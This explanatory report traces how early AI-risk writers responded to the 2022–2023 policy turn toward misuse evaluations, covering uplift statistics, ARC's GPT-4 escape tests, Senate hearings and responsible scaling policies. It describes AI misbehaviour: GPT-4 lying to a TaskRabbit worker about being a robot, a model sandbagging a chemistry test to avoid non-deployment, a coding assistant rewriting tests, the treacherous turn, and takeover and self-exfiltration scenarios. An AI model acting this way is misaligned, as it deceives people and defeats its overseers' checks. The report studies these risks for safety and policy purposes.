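# How founding AI-risk thinkers responded to the policy turn toward misuse evaluations

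## The early writers and what misuse tests measure

Misuse evaluations test whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon or break into computer systems. From 2023 on, governments and the leading AI companies built much of their safety testing around them. The people who first warned about advanced AI, mostly in the 2000s and early 2010s, had worried instead that AI systems would pursue their own aims and that nobody could stop them. Some of these writers called the new tests minor or misleading, while others embraced them as a first step toward binding rules. It is harder to tell whether any of them changed their minds about the danger itself, partly because people mean several things when they say that one risk is bigger than another.

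### Who counts as a founding thinker

The label "founding AI-risk thinkers" covers people and organizations that argued in public, before 2016, that advanced AI might escape human control. The worry is older than any of them; Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone, in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, start its history with Alan Turing. The main figures are these:

- Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught researcher, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, and within a few years had turned to warning that AI might threaten human survival.
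- MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the same institute under a later name. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, gave its aim as reducing the risk of catastrophe from an "intelligence explosion", I. J. Good's 1965 idea of machines that make themselves smarter and smarter.
- Nate Soares joined MIRI in 2014 and became its executive director a year later.
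- Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), which took the argument to a wide readership.
- Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, co-wrote the standard AI textbook and began warning about loss of control in the press in 2014.
- Paul Christiano wrote early technical work on keeping AI systems under human direction and later founded the Alignment Research Center.
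- The Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark and others set up in 2014, organized an open letter on AI safety research the following January.
- Holden Karnofsky is the odd one out. In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the Singularity Institute, and later, at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, became one of the field's main funders.

Evan Hubinger, Richard Ngo, Zvi Mowshowitz, Dario Amodei and Connor Leahy appear here only as people the founding thinkers argued with, although some of them have influenced testing more than most of those listed. The cutoff is a little arbitrary, since Amodei's best-known early safety paper, which Christiano co-wrote, came out in June 2016.

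### Misuse, misalignment and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people cause on purpose with an AI system that does what they ask. If a chemist who wants to hurt people asks a model for help making a nerve agent and the model helps, that is misuse, even though the system worked in the narrow sense that it followed its user's instructions. Misalignment is an AI system pursuing aims that its developers and users did not intend. In a minor, everyday case, a coding assistant that cannot fix a program may rewrite the tests so that the broken program passes. Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems, and misalignment is usually assumed to be the cause.

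In 2026, Carter Musheno wrote a two-part explainer, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It describes misalignment as a range from ordinary errors to lasting hostile objectives. In the middle of the range, a model deceives or breaks a rule because doing so advances some goal. Musheno finds evidence of these middle cases, mostly from staged experiments, but none that any deployed model has developed lasting hostile objectives. The founding thinkers were mainly concerned with such objectives.

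A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that would make serious harm possible, whoever directs it. In the second part of the explainer, CSIS describes such tests as measuring what a model can enable an actor to accomplish, and adds that the actor is sometimes the model itself. Whether a model is obedient or reliable doesn't determine whether it is dangerous.

Testers also have to bring out a model's best performance through prompting, tools and extra training, a process called elicitation. If they do this poorly, a low score may mean that the model lacks the skill or that the testers failed to elicit it, and an attacker with months to spare may do better than a tester with a week. A model may also underperform on purpose. In an experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research that CSIS recounts, a model taking a chemistry test found a note saying that its developers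 would not deploy it if it performed too well, and it reasoned that it should deliberately get some questions wrong. Misuse tests therefore assume that the model is not deliberately underperforming, which is an assumption about alignment.

### How to calculate uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a harmful task with a model than with other available help, such as web search. Tests need this comparison because libraries and search engines already contain plenty of dangerous information, and a model that repeats it adds little. CSIS pictures each would-be attacker on a ladder below a gate, which marks the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible. The rungs include money, training, equipment and materials. The attacker may already have some of these, and the model supplies some of the missing ones. Uplift therefore depends on the person and the task as well as the model. The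 same model might greatly help a trained team that lacks a single skill but be no help to a beginner without a laboratory.

In a hypothetical trial, 200 volunteers with no training in biology attempt a harmless laboratory task that stands in for a dangerous one. Researchers randomly assign 100 to web search only and 100 to the model. Ten people in the web group and 20 in the model group succeed.

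The success rates are 10% and 20%, a difference of 10 percentage points and a ratio of 2. Had the rates been 1% and 2%, the ratio would still have been 2, but the difference would have been only one point. If 1,000 people made the attempt, the first pair of rates would mean 100 additional successes and the second pair 10. A headline that a model "doubles" someone's chances gives the ratio but omits the difference in percentage points.

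Some trials report odds, which are successes divided by failures. Here the odds are 20/80 = 0.25 with the model and 10/90 ≈ 0.11 without it, so the odds ratio is 2.25, close to the ratio of the rates, which is 2. The two measures differ more when success is common. With rates of 80% and 50%, the model group succeeds 1.6 times as often, but the odds ratio is 4.

Now suppose that the model really does double the success rate from 10% to 20%, and that the researchers can afford only 20 people in each group. They should expect four successes against two. Chance can easily swamp a gap of two people. In about a quarter of such trials the model group would do no better than the web group, and sometimes it would do worse. The standard error of the difference is

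√(0.10 × 0.90 / 20 + 0.20 × 0.80 / 20) ≈ 0.11,

or 11 percentage points, which is larger than the effect itself. Even a trial that happened to hit the true rates exactly would give a 95% confidence interval running from about −12 points to +32. That range takes in a model that slightly hinders people and one that more than quadruples their success rate. Larger groups help, though slowly:

| People in each group | Approximate chance of a statistically significant result when the true rates are 10% and 20% |
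|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 52% |
| 200 | 81% |

Trials need far more people when success is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 1% to 2%, researchers would need roughly 2,300 people in each group. The tasks that matter most for weapons are the hardest ones, where almost nobody succeeds unaided. A finding of "no significant difference" can therefore mean either that the model is useless or that the trial was too small. This matters for interpreting real trials. CSIS reports that one found a large effect on written protocols, while another, with 153 people in a laboratory, found no significant effect on completing the work.

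### The ranking before 2022

The early texts that people usually cite for the ranking of risks show which sources of danger their authors considered, but none gives a figure for the risk of AI misuse.

*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008) includes a chapter on AI by Yudkowsky that focuses on a well-meaning programmer. Yudkowsky divides failure into two kinds. In technical failure, the code does not do what the programmer thinks it does, as when a neural network that the army wanted to spot camouflaged tanks learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones, a story Yudkowsky admits may be apocryphal. Philosophical failure means successfully building the wrong thing, as when a programmer builds a favorite political system into a powerful AI, believing it will make people happy. Yudkowsky writes that people who cause huge catastrophes "need not be evil, or even unusually stupid."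 In a draft of the chapter, Yudkowsky (2006) argues more directly than in the printed introduction that few people would knowingly push a button that destroys the world, so the case to fear is the one in which they are wrong about what the button does.

Malicious people play a minor part in the printed chapter. In one scenario, a benign international consortium defends the world against hostile nanotechnology, but then somebody uses the cheap computing power that nanotechnology provides to build an unfriendly AI by brute force. The chapter gives no probabilities because Yudkowsky thought that AI, unlike asteroid strikes, had no actuarial record to base them on.

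Six years later, in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI finds a way to satisfy its goal, but one its sponsor would hate, and may hide the plan until it is too strong for anyone to resist. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an outline of the argument from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, gives the book's central thesis as the claim that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome of a superintelligence explosion. The word "default" matters because it means no one has to intend the catastrophe. Bostrom writes in the preface that after describing the powers of such a system, the book turns to the control problem, which is how to shape what the system does.

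The reading guide *Superintelligence 13* explains that Bostrom splits that problem in two. The old problem is how a sponsor gets human employees to carry out the sponsor's wishes, and the new one is how a developer gets the AI to carry out the developer's. Misuse doesn't fit neatly into this scheme, because a terrorist with an obedient model has, for practical purposes, solved the new problem. Someone who believes that nobody is close to solving it for very powerful systems will naturally see obedient superintelligence in the wrong hands as a remote concern.

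Early writers on AI risk also counted engineered disease among the dangers. In 2011 the blogger Alexander Kruel began sending experts a fixed set of questions for an *Interview Series On Risks From AI*. Shane Legg, who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind in 2010, ranked AI as the number one risk of the century and an engineered pathogen as a close second, but admitted to knowing little about pathogens. Legg was no more confident about AI, putting the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at maybe 5%, maybe 50%, and doubting that anyone had a good estimate.

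Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated existential risks in the 2020 book *The Precipice* and explained the estimates in an interview with Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), *#72 – Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*. Ord put the overall chance of an existential catastrophe within a century at one in six. The estimate for unaligned AI was 10%, which Ord broke down into a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity, multiplied by a 20% chance that they then lose control of the future. The estimates for pandemics were one in 30 for engineered ones and one in 10,000 for natural ones.

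On these figures, AI is three times as dangerous as engineered disease. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning in the book that the numbers are there to show "the right order of magnitude". A factor of three falls within one order of magnitude, so the estimates give only weak support for ranking one risk above the other. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, the pandemic figure includes accidents in laboratories that make viruses more dangerous, state weapons programs, and cults that want everyone dead, so it is not an estimate of AI misuse. Ord remarks that such cults have the worst intentions but far fewer resources than an army. If AI models supplied some of what the cults lack, the one-in-30 figure would presumably have to rise, and the added risk would be counted under biology even though it came from AI.

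At least one early funder, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, saw this connection. Tallinn, who had put millions into research on the control problem, called AI "a kind of meta-risk" in an article carried by the Oxford Martin School, and gave synthetic biology as an example of a danger that AI could amplify. He still put AI first because he thought getting AI right would help with the other dangers, but addressing those dangers would not help with AI. Yudkowsky had made much the same argument about nanotechnology in 2008.

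### One capability, two users

The best-known scenario in this literature is biological. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone, Yudkowsky (2022) imagines a system that gets onto the internet, emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, and bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know who is giving the instructions to mix what arrives. The mixture assembles into a crude molecular factory, which builds better machinery that spreads through the air and kills people all at once. The 2008 chapter contains an earlier version, in which Yudkowsky guessed that an extremely fast mind might need about a week.

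The AI is the attacker in Yudkowsky's scenario, so the scenario belongs with loss of control, but biology evaluations try to measure a good part of the skill involved. In Noahpinion's *Updated thoughts on AI risk* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith compared the scenario with his own earlier worry about a chatbot that teaches bioterrorists, and added that a doomsday virus would probably be easier to make than self-copying machines. The overlap is closest in laboratory work. An uplift trial measures whether a model can talk an untrained person through practical tasks, and Yudkowsky's AI would have to do the same with its unwitting helper. The instructions could be nearly the same whether the person or the AI is the attacker.

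Developers cannot easily limit an AI system's skill to good purposes. *AGI Ruin* gives the example that nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, because the method for driving red cars also works for blue ones.

The overlap has limits. Yudkowsky's AI designs machinery that no human has ever made, whereas trials with novices usually test known methods, so a poor result is weak evidence about what a far more capable system could invent. Capability tests also don't measure motive. The 2008 chapter calls the mistake of inferring motive from capability the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. A superintelligence could bake a cheesecake the size of a city, but it wouldn't necessarily want to. Some people have already shown that they want mass death, so the remaining uncertainty about misuse is whether they can cause it. With loss of control, the AI's motive is itself in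 dispute, so the same test score settles less of the question than it does for misuse.

Protections also differ in whether they work against AIs as well as people. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen their orders, and a good screen would stop a dangerous sequence whether a person or an AI ordered it. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests works only against human users, because a model acting on its own has no request to refuse.

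The two users may also be converging. In Smith's 2026 scenario, a terrorist removes a model's safeguards, then leaves it to design the viruses and hack into automated laboratories to make them. The terrorist contributes little beyond the intent to cause harm. An evaluation of how far such a system can get unaided would be hard to classify as a test of either misuse or loss of control.

### Four senses of a risk ranking

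Kruel asked respondents which extinction risk was most likely to have the greatest negative impact on their own long-term goals if nobody did anything about it. In 2011, Legg put AI first and pathogens second. His ranking is harder to interpret than it looks because the question combined likelihood and damage. A person might mean at least four separate things by putting one risk above another.

Risks can be ranked by probability, as Ord does when he gives unaligned AI a 10% chance of causing existential catastrophe and engineered pandemics one in 30. They can also be ranked by severity. Ord counts only existential catastrophes, in which humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, so he would not count a pandemic that killed a hundred million people and left civilization standing. Yudkowsky uses a similar threshold. In *AGI Ruin*, he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50%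 chance of killing more than a billion people, and he treats any outcome with survivors as a solution to the alignment problem. Almost every terrorist attack that misuse tests aim to prevent falls below that threshold, however likely it may be.

Dangers also arrive at different times. Someone could expect models to help with weapons several years before any model could take over, and still think takeover is the more likely catastrophe over the century. Which problem people should work on first is a separate question, and Tallinn's argument about leverage applies to it.

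The last sense is ease of testing or regulating. In 2008 Yudkowsky wrote that governments trying to limit nuclear weapons can concentrate on plutonium and enriched uranium, whereas the raw materials of AI were already in every wristwatch and dishwasher. Misuse is easier to test and regulate because researchers can measure uplift by randomly assigning volunteers to two groups, and a legislator can understand the result. No comparable experiment exists for whether a future system would turn against its makers, and Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that a failed first attempt at aligning such a system would leave nobody to learn from it.

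The four rankings are independent, so a person can consistently think that loss of control is more probable and more severe than misuse, but that misuse will come sooner and is easier to test for. Support for a bioweapons test is evidence only about the ranking by ease of testing. Only a revised probability, a changed view of how much damage misuse could do, or a different expectation about which danger comes first would be evidence that someone had come to see the danger itself differently.

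## From tests of AI escape to tests of weapons help, 2022 to summer 2023

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then invited outsiders to look for dangers in it. More than 50 experts took part before the model's release in March 2023. One group, from Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC), worked on misalignment and tested whether the model could escape the control of the people running it. These were among the first outside tests of a leading model for dangerous abilities. The *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety report OpenAI published with the release, also describes specialists in weapons and cybersecurity who probed the model in the same program. Tests for escape and misuse began together, and by July 2023 weapons had become the top priority.

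### What ARC tested in GPT-4

A language model on its own only produces text, so ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand jobs to copies of itself. The researchers asked whether this program, given a rented server, a little money and paid access to a language model, could earn more money, set up more copies and make itself harder to shut down.

Beth Barnes, who led the team, described the method in *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a June 2023 interview. The team imagined the easiest path to a takeover, picked out the hardest steps and turned them into tasks. GPT-4's tasks included installing another language model on a new server, phishing a particular person and hiding its traces.

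In the best-known task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit about a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. In the 2024 podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes told Daniel Filan that her team had been "messing around" and had not considered the exchange very significant.

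The amount of help the model received mattered more for the result. GPT-4 could not browse the web, so a person followed its instructions for what to click and type. The researchers also corrected certain mistakes by hand, such as references to text that wasn't there, because they expected further training to remove them. After getting help with one obstacle, the model usually failed at the next. It could list the steps of a phishing campaign, but it would send the email before building the fake website that the email linked to. A model that fails even with this much help would probably also fail without it.

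OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of copying itself and gathering resources on its own. The evidence for this was limited, because ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the tasks) and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved some problems better. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment would require ARC to test the final version with its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without waiting for those experiments. The finding still seems to have held up. Barnes told Filan that the team had forecast how many hidden abilities the public would find in GPT-4 after release, and the actual number was at the low end of their forecast.

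ARC's team later named this group of skills "autonomous replication and adaptation". Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, with Christiano as last author, built four agents and tested them on twelve tasks in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The agents completed only the easiest tasks.

### Why Barnes's team chose autonomy

In 2023, the interviewer asked Barnes why her team studied takeover and left bioweapons and cybercrime to others. Barnes replied that most technologies let people do dangerous things, but the damage tends to be limited because a person has to decide to use them each time. A system that seeks power and runs without a person, she said, has no such limit. But she didn't accept that the subjects were separate, because the easiest path to takeover might involve "giving some confused humans some instructions to make some bioweapons". Yudkowsky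 had published a similar scenario a year earlier.

Barnes's team set its threshold for danger at the point where a model could plausibly replicate itself if nobody resisted. She wanted companies to check for this before training a much larger model as well as before releasing one, since using a dangerous model inside the company could be almost as risky as selling it.

By 2024 she had a fuller set of reasons, though they may be neater than her original ones. She told Filan that a model that can acquire money and computers will be able to do serious damage sooner than one confined to a chat window, so testing for autonomy was a good way to find the earliest danger. She added that a single test covered many threats, including a small group ordering a model to seize all the computing power it can, and that other organizations knew more about biology and chemistry than hers did.

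Barnes's most interesting reason is that negative results from tests for weapons help become unreliable if the model passes the autonomy threshold. Suppose evaluators spend a month trying to get bioweapons advice out of a model and fail. Their finding holds only if nobody else will try much harder. A model that could earn large sums and run many copies of itself could put far more work into the problem than the evaluators did, so they could not rule out that it would succeed.

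The team became the independent organization METR and has continued to focus on autonomous capabilities. In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in new funding commitments, with the study of those capabilities first among the planned uses.

### What the weapons and cyber experts found

The weapons specialists on the GPT-4 program used a simpler method. They put the same questions about nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without making it less accurate. This early measurement of uplift was rough because the testers were experts, while OpenAI judged that people without scientific training had the most to gain. The model's answers were often too vague to use, and the longer ones contained more errors. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical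 substances.

The cybersecurity experts found that GPT-4 could explain some weaknesses in short pieces of code but was poor at writing programs to exploit them. It was better at drafting deceptive emails when given background on the target.

One chemist connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, modifying molecules and checking suppliers' catalogs. Starting from a harmless leukemia drug, the system found similar chemicals for sale. When the chemist tried to buy one, the supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the package arrived at the chemist's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had recognized the chemist as a university researcher or made a mistake.

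None of these testers needed a theory about GPT-4's goals. They also had a small positive result to report, whereas ARC had found that GPT-4 did not yet pose the risk ARC was testing for.

Refusals offered limited reassurance in either case. OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse dangerous requests, but the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average exam scores of 73.7% before the round of training that shaped its behavior and 74.0% after. The training had changed the model's behavior but not its knowledge, at least as measured by multiple-choice questions.

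### One framework for both dangers

*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar et al., May 2023) proposed a common plan for such tests. Its 21 authors included Christiano and researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The plan paired dangerous-capability evaluations with alignment evaluations, which test whether a model is inclined to do harm. Its working rule was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough for extreme harm, "assuming misuse and/or misalignment". Developers could then postpone the question of whether the attacker would be a user or the model itself. They would need both strong controls on users and strong evidence of the model's own good behavior for any model with those abilities.

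"Model evaluation for extreme risks" counted harm as extreme if, for example, it killed tens of thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A single successful biological attack could do that much harm, though it is far less than human extinction, the outcome that most concerned the founding thinkers. Christiano's signature on the paper shows that he thought harm on this scale was worth testing for, but not how he ranked the two dangers.

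Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment evaluations to be the harder half of the plan. Companies could start measuring capabilities at once, but measuring alignment was still a research problem. A model may state that it does not object to being shut down, they pointed out, without giving any evidence of how it would act if it had a real chance to prevent the shutdown. A model that recognized a test might also behave well only for the test. Shevlane and colleagues also wanted some tests whose results people with little technical knowledge could understand, and a test of weapons help easily meets that requirement, but they warned against trusting evaluation results too much.

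### The Senate hearings and the White House commitments

Self-replication was still prominent in Washington's discussions of AI in spring 2023. On May 16, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed to the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law that models should have to pass specific safety tests before deployment. His example was a test of whether a model could "self-replicate and self-exfiltrate into the wild", meaning copy itself and escape. He also suggested help with novel biological agents as a possible threshold for licensing.

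On July 21, 2023, the White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The first was to have people inside and outside each company attack new models in search of dangers. The companies promised to give significant attention to five areas, with biological, chemical and radiological risks listed first, cyber capabilities second, and the ability of models to copy themselves fourth.

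Four days later, the same subcommittee heard from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Stuart Russell. In the transcript, *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), Amodei sorted the risks by date. Bias and misinformation were already present, misuse of science and engineering skills would come next, and truly autonomous models that might threaten humanity were a long-term risk. He focused on the second group because of its "alarming combination of imminence and severity". Anthropic had spent six months working with biosecurity experts to study whether AI could help people make biological weapons. Models at the time could fill in some of the missing steps, but incompletely and unreliably. Amodei expected a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all of them in two to three years.

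That ordering mostly reflected timing. When the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, asked about superhuman AI, Amodei said that the risks from autonomous models were further away than the biological ones, though it "might not be a whole lot more".

| Date in 2023 | Who | What came first | Where the other dangers stood |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | OpenAI, in the GPT-4 system card | False statements by the model | Weapons fifth, cyber seventh, power-seeking and similar behavior eighth |
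| May 16 | Altman | Self-replication, as the example of a safety test | New biological agents, as a possible licensing threshold |
| May | Shevlane and colleagues | Cyberattack | Weapons fifth, self-proliferation ninth and last |
| July 21 | White House commitments | Biological, chemical and radiological weapons | Cyber second, self-replication fourth |
| July 25 | Amodei | Biological weapons | Autonomous models, as a long-term risk |
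| July 25 | Russell | Control of AI systems | Bioweapons help, as a ground for recall |

Position on a list is weak evidence of importance. OpenAI noted that its list was not a ranking, and Altman and Amodei ran different companies, so the change between May and July does not show that anyone changed their mind. Still, the commitments gave companies and officials a common agenda with weapons listed first.

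Officials had several reasons to start with biological weapons. Amodei could give them a timeframe, and Blumenthal repeated a version of it in his opening statement, putting some of the most severe biological dangers two years away. Anthropic had also briefed government officials, all of whom found the results "disquieting", according to Amodei. Governments already had biological weapons specialists, export controls and licenses for dangerous materials. The chemist's mail-order experiment shows the kind of gap that such specialists know how to close. No office had comparable experience with software that deliberately copies itself and resists removal.

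The senators also discussed loss of control. Blumenthal began with the public's fear of a device "out of control, autonomous, self-replicating", and in the same sentence imagined it creating pandemic viruses. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI and the third witness, guessed that good regulation could cut the chance of a rogue AI by a factor of perhaps 100. But Blumenthal described superhuman AI largely through examples of viruses and poisoned water, which made the more abstract fear concrete.

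Blumenthal also called the White House commitments "unspecific and unenforceable", and complained that on the most serious issues the companies had promised nothing more than attention. Barnes, Christiano and a colleague had been working since late 2022 on firmer promises, which became the responsible scaling policies of autumn 2023.

### Russell's recall rule and red lines

Russell argued for some of the same rules on different grounds. In written testimony that the Center for Human-Compatible AI published in *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he says he has spent the past decade studying how people can keep power, forever, over entities that will become more powerful than they are. He told the senators that nobody knows what objectives large language models have, because they learn to imitate people and probably absorb human goals in the process.

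Two of the measures Russell then proposed relate to the tests. The first would require operators to use a kill switch if a system broke into other computers or replicated itself. The second would require companies to recall a system that broke the rules, for example by defaming a real person or helping terrorists build biological weapons, and would bar them from selling it again until they had shown that the offense would never recur.

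According to the Senate Judiciary Committee transcript, Russell expected recall to redirect money. He estimated that startups working on artificial general intelligence were receiving roughly $10 billion a month, about ten times the budget of the US National Science Foundation, and no agency could match that. But a company that might go out of business over a recall would have a strong incentive to find out how its systems worked or to build ones it could understand. In Russell's view, a rule about bioweapons would therefore also help with the control problem, by pushing companies toward the understanding he thought they needed to keep control of more powerful systems later.

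He afterwards developed these measures into a proposal for "red lines", behavior that no AI system may ever show. Self-replication, breaking into other computers and helping with bioweapons stand on one list, with no division between misuse and misalignment, and developers must prove before release that their systems will not cross the lines. (Russell later supported SB 1047, a California bill that also put duties on developers.)

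This differs from ordinary testing in its burden of proof. If testers make 10,000 dangerous requests and the model refuses every one, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a million such requests from the public might produce 300 dangerous answers. This estimate assumes the public asks in the same ways as the testers, which determined attackers will not. Russell wanted guarantees more like those in nuclear engineering, where by his account the accepted rate of major core accidents had fallen from one in 10,000 years to one in 10 million years.

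Barnes was moving in a similar direction, and hoped that companies would do more to argue that their models fell below the danger threshold. But her proposal allowed a model through if careful testing found it too weak to be dangerous, while Russell's required proof that nobody could supply for a large language model. He expected developers to object that this was too hard, and told the senators, "This is no excuse." If strictly enforced, Russell's rule would keep every current chatbot off the market until the science improved.

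### Yudkowsky's call for a shutdown

Other founding thinkers had asked for a halt more directly. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. By the July hearing it also endorsed a broader program of regulation. *US Senate Hearing 'Oversight of AI'* (Aguirre, 2023), the institute's statement that day, listed misuse, unintended consequences and misalignment as possible sources of catastrophe.

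Yudkowsky refused to sign the open letter because he thought it asked for too little. He explained why in TIME magazine on March 29, two weeks after GPT-4 came out. He wrote that the most likely result of building a superhumanly intelligent AI under anything like current conditions was that everyone on Earth would die. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide ban on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He called on governments to shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track sales of new ones, and cap the computing power anyone could use for training, lowering the cap as methods improved. He also wrote that they should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike.

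This plan does not use misuse tests. Its ceiling is on computing power, which inspectors can measure before a model exists, so a company could not get permission to continue by showing that its model was useless to terrorists. Nor could it get permission by citing ARC's finding that GPT-4 could not copy itself, because in Yudkowsky's view a later training run might produce the fatal system.

The article mentions biology twice. Yudkowsky repeated his scenario of an AI that orders DNA by email. He also wrote that, if he had complete freedom to write the laws, he might make one exception to the ban, for AIs trained only on problems in biology and biotechnology. They could not be trained on text from the internet, or to the point where they began to talk or plan. Someone worried mainly about bioweapons would want to test those models first.

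## The dispute over capability thresholds, autumn 2023

The firmer promises that Barnes and Christiano had been working on became public in September 2023. Anthropic published the first responsible scaling policy (RSP) on September 19, and a week later ARC Evals, as Barnes's team was then called, explained the general idea. In an RSP, a company commits in writing to capability thresholds, which are test results that are supposed to make it add stated protections or stop. Until then, nobody had been obliged to act on a worrying result from a weapons test. By the end of October, people who agreed that AI might kill everyone were arguing in public about whether these promises would slow the companies down or help them carry on.

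### How a responsible scaling policy works

ARC Evals wanted companies to keep their protections ahead of their models' dangerous abilities. In METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, the team divided a good policy into five parts:

- Limits are the test results that would make it unsafe to keep scaling up.
- Protections are the safety measures that the company relies on to prevent a catastrophe below those limits.
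- Evaluation covers how the company tests its models, and how often, so that it catches early signs of danger.
- Response is what the company does if a model passes a limit and better protections will take time. It has to be ready to pause.
- Accountability covers how outsiders can check that the company is keeping its word, and how it avoids changing the policy hastily or in secret.

"Scaling" here includes training bigger models, but the team also counted better tools, prompts or fine-tuning, which can make an existing model more dangerous.

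The team then worked through two examples, which it described as best guesses: a model that could help with bioweapons, and one capable of the "autonomous replication and adaptation" that Barnes's group had tested for in GPT-4. In both cases, containing the risk depends on protecting the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's safeguards.

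| | Help with bioweapons | Self-replication |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | Walk a would-be terrorist through laboratory procedures | Acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to obstacles |
| Who might cause the harm | Terrorists | Terrorists or rogue states, and possibly the model itself |
| Security needed | Strong enough that nobody malicious can steal the weights | Strong enough that the model cannot copy out its own weights either |
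| Other protections | Refusals, monitoring and limits on use that work very reliably | In the longer run, assurance that the model is aligned, or a society able to shut down rogue copies |
| If the protections are missing | No use of the model, even inside the company, if users could get weapons help from it; no further models with this ability if thieves could steal the weights | Extremely secure settings only, a pause in development, or both |

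In the bioweapons example, a company has a fairly clear list of protections to build. It could even keep selling the model for medical research if it blocked harmful uses and prevented theft. The self-replication example requires similar security, but some of its other protections depended on science that did not exist in 2023. The team thought a policy might have to commit the company to an indefinite pause for abilities that could cause human extinction, or that could automate AI research and speed up progress.

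The policy also included an exception that let a company keep scaling if it believed that its competitors' scaling posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company would then have to tell its employees, its board and governments that its own scaling was no longer safe. The team added this clause because otherwise careful companies might stop while careless ones went ahead.

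Anthropic's policy sorted models into AI safety levels, modeled on laboratory biosafety levels. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, compared with sources such as search engines, or if it showed early signs of being able to replicate itself. Anthropic published a threshold for the second condition, which a model crossed if it passed at least half the tasks. It passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries.

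The threshold is stricter than it sounds. A model with a 10% chance of success on each try has a 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% chance of passing a task in ten tries. If the same held for every task, the model would usually pass more than half of them and cross the threshold. A model with a 5% chance per try would pass about 40% of the tasks and usually stay below it. In *All of Beth Barnes's Comments + Replies*, Barnes singled out the elicitation method, which her team had helped draft, as important to her. She also wanted testers to spend about $1,000 on computing for each task and to fine-tune the model on similar tasks.

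Anthropic promised to test its models again each time it increased effective compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods) fourfold. It aimed to set each warning threshold so that a model reaching it would still need at least six times more effective compute to become dangerous. A model that fell just short of the threshold should therefore face another test before it became dangerous. This margin depended on abilities growing fairly smoothly with compute, which nobody could guarantee.

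### Christiano's case for thresholds

ARC Evals credited Christiano with much of the thinking behind responsible scaling policies (RSPs) and thanked Karnofsky for help with framing, so two of the early figures had shaped the idea. On October 24, in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano (2023) wrote that developers did not understand AI well enough to deploy superhuman systems without considerable risk, and that their security was too weak even to train such systems safely. Unless protections improved, he thought, developers would have to pause at some point. But he judged the current risk low enough that a company could defend continuing if it had a good plan for noticing danger and reacting to it.

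The policy appealed partly because people could support it without agreeing about the risk. Someone who expects a catastrophe will expect the tests to detect danger soon and halt development. Someone who thinks the fears are overblown will expect the tests to find nothing, so promising to halt seems to give up little. They can let the results settle their disagreement. All of this depends on the tests being accurate, as METR acknowledged. If the tests miss a danger, development continues as the optimist wanted, but the pessimist gets no protection.

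Christiano also expected RSPs to make regulation more likely, because officials could see what the companies already did, cite it to justify a law, and draw on people who had run such tests. He said he would have significant reservations about RSPs if he thought they would make regulation harder. He thought that voluntary promises would never cover every developer and that the public should demand more safety than companies would volunteer. He believed a sufficiently competent state would regulate immediately.

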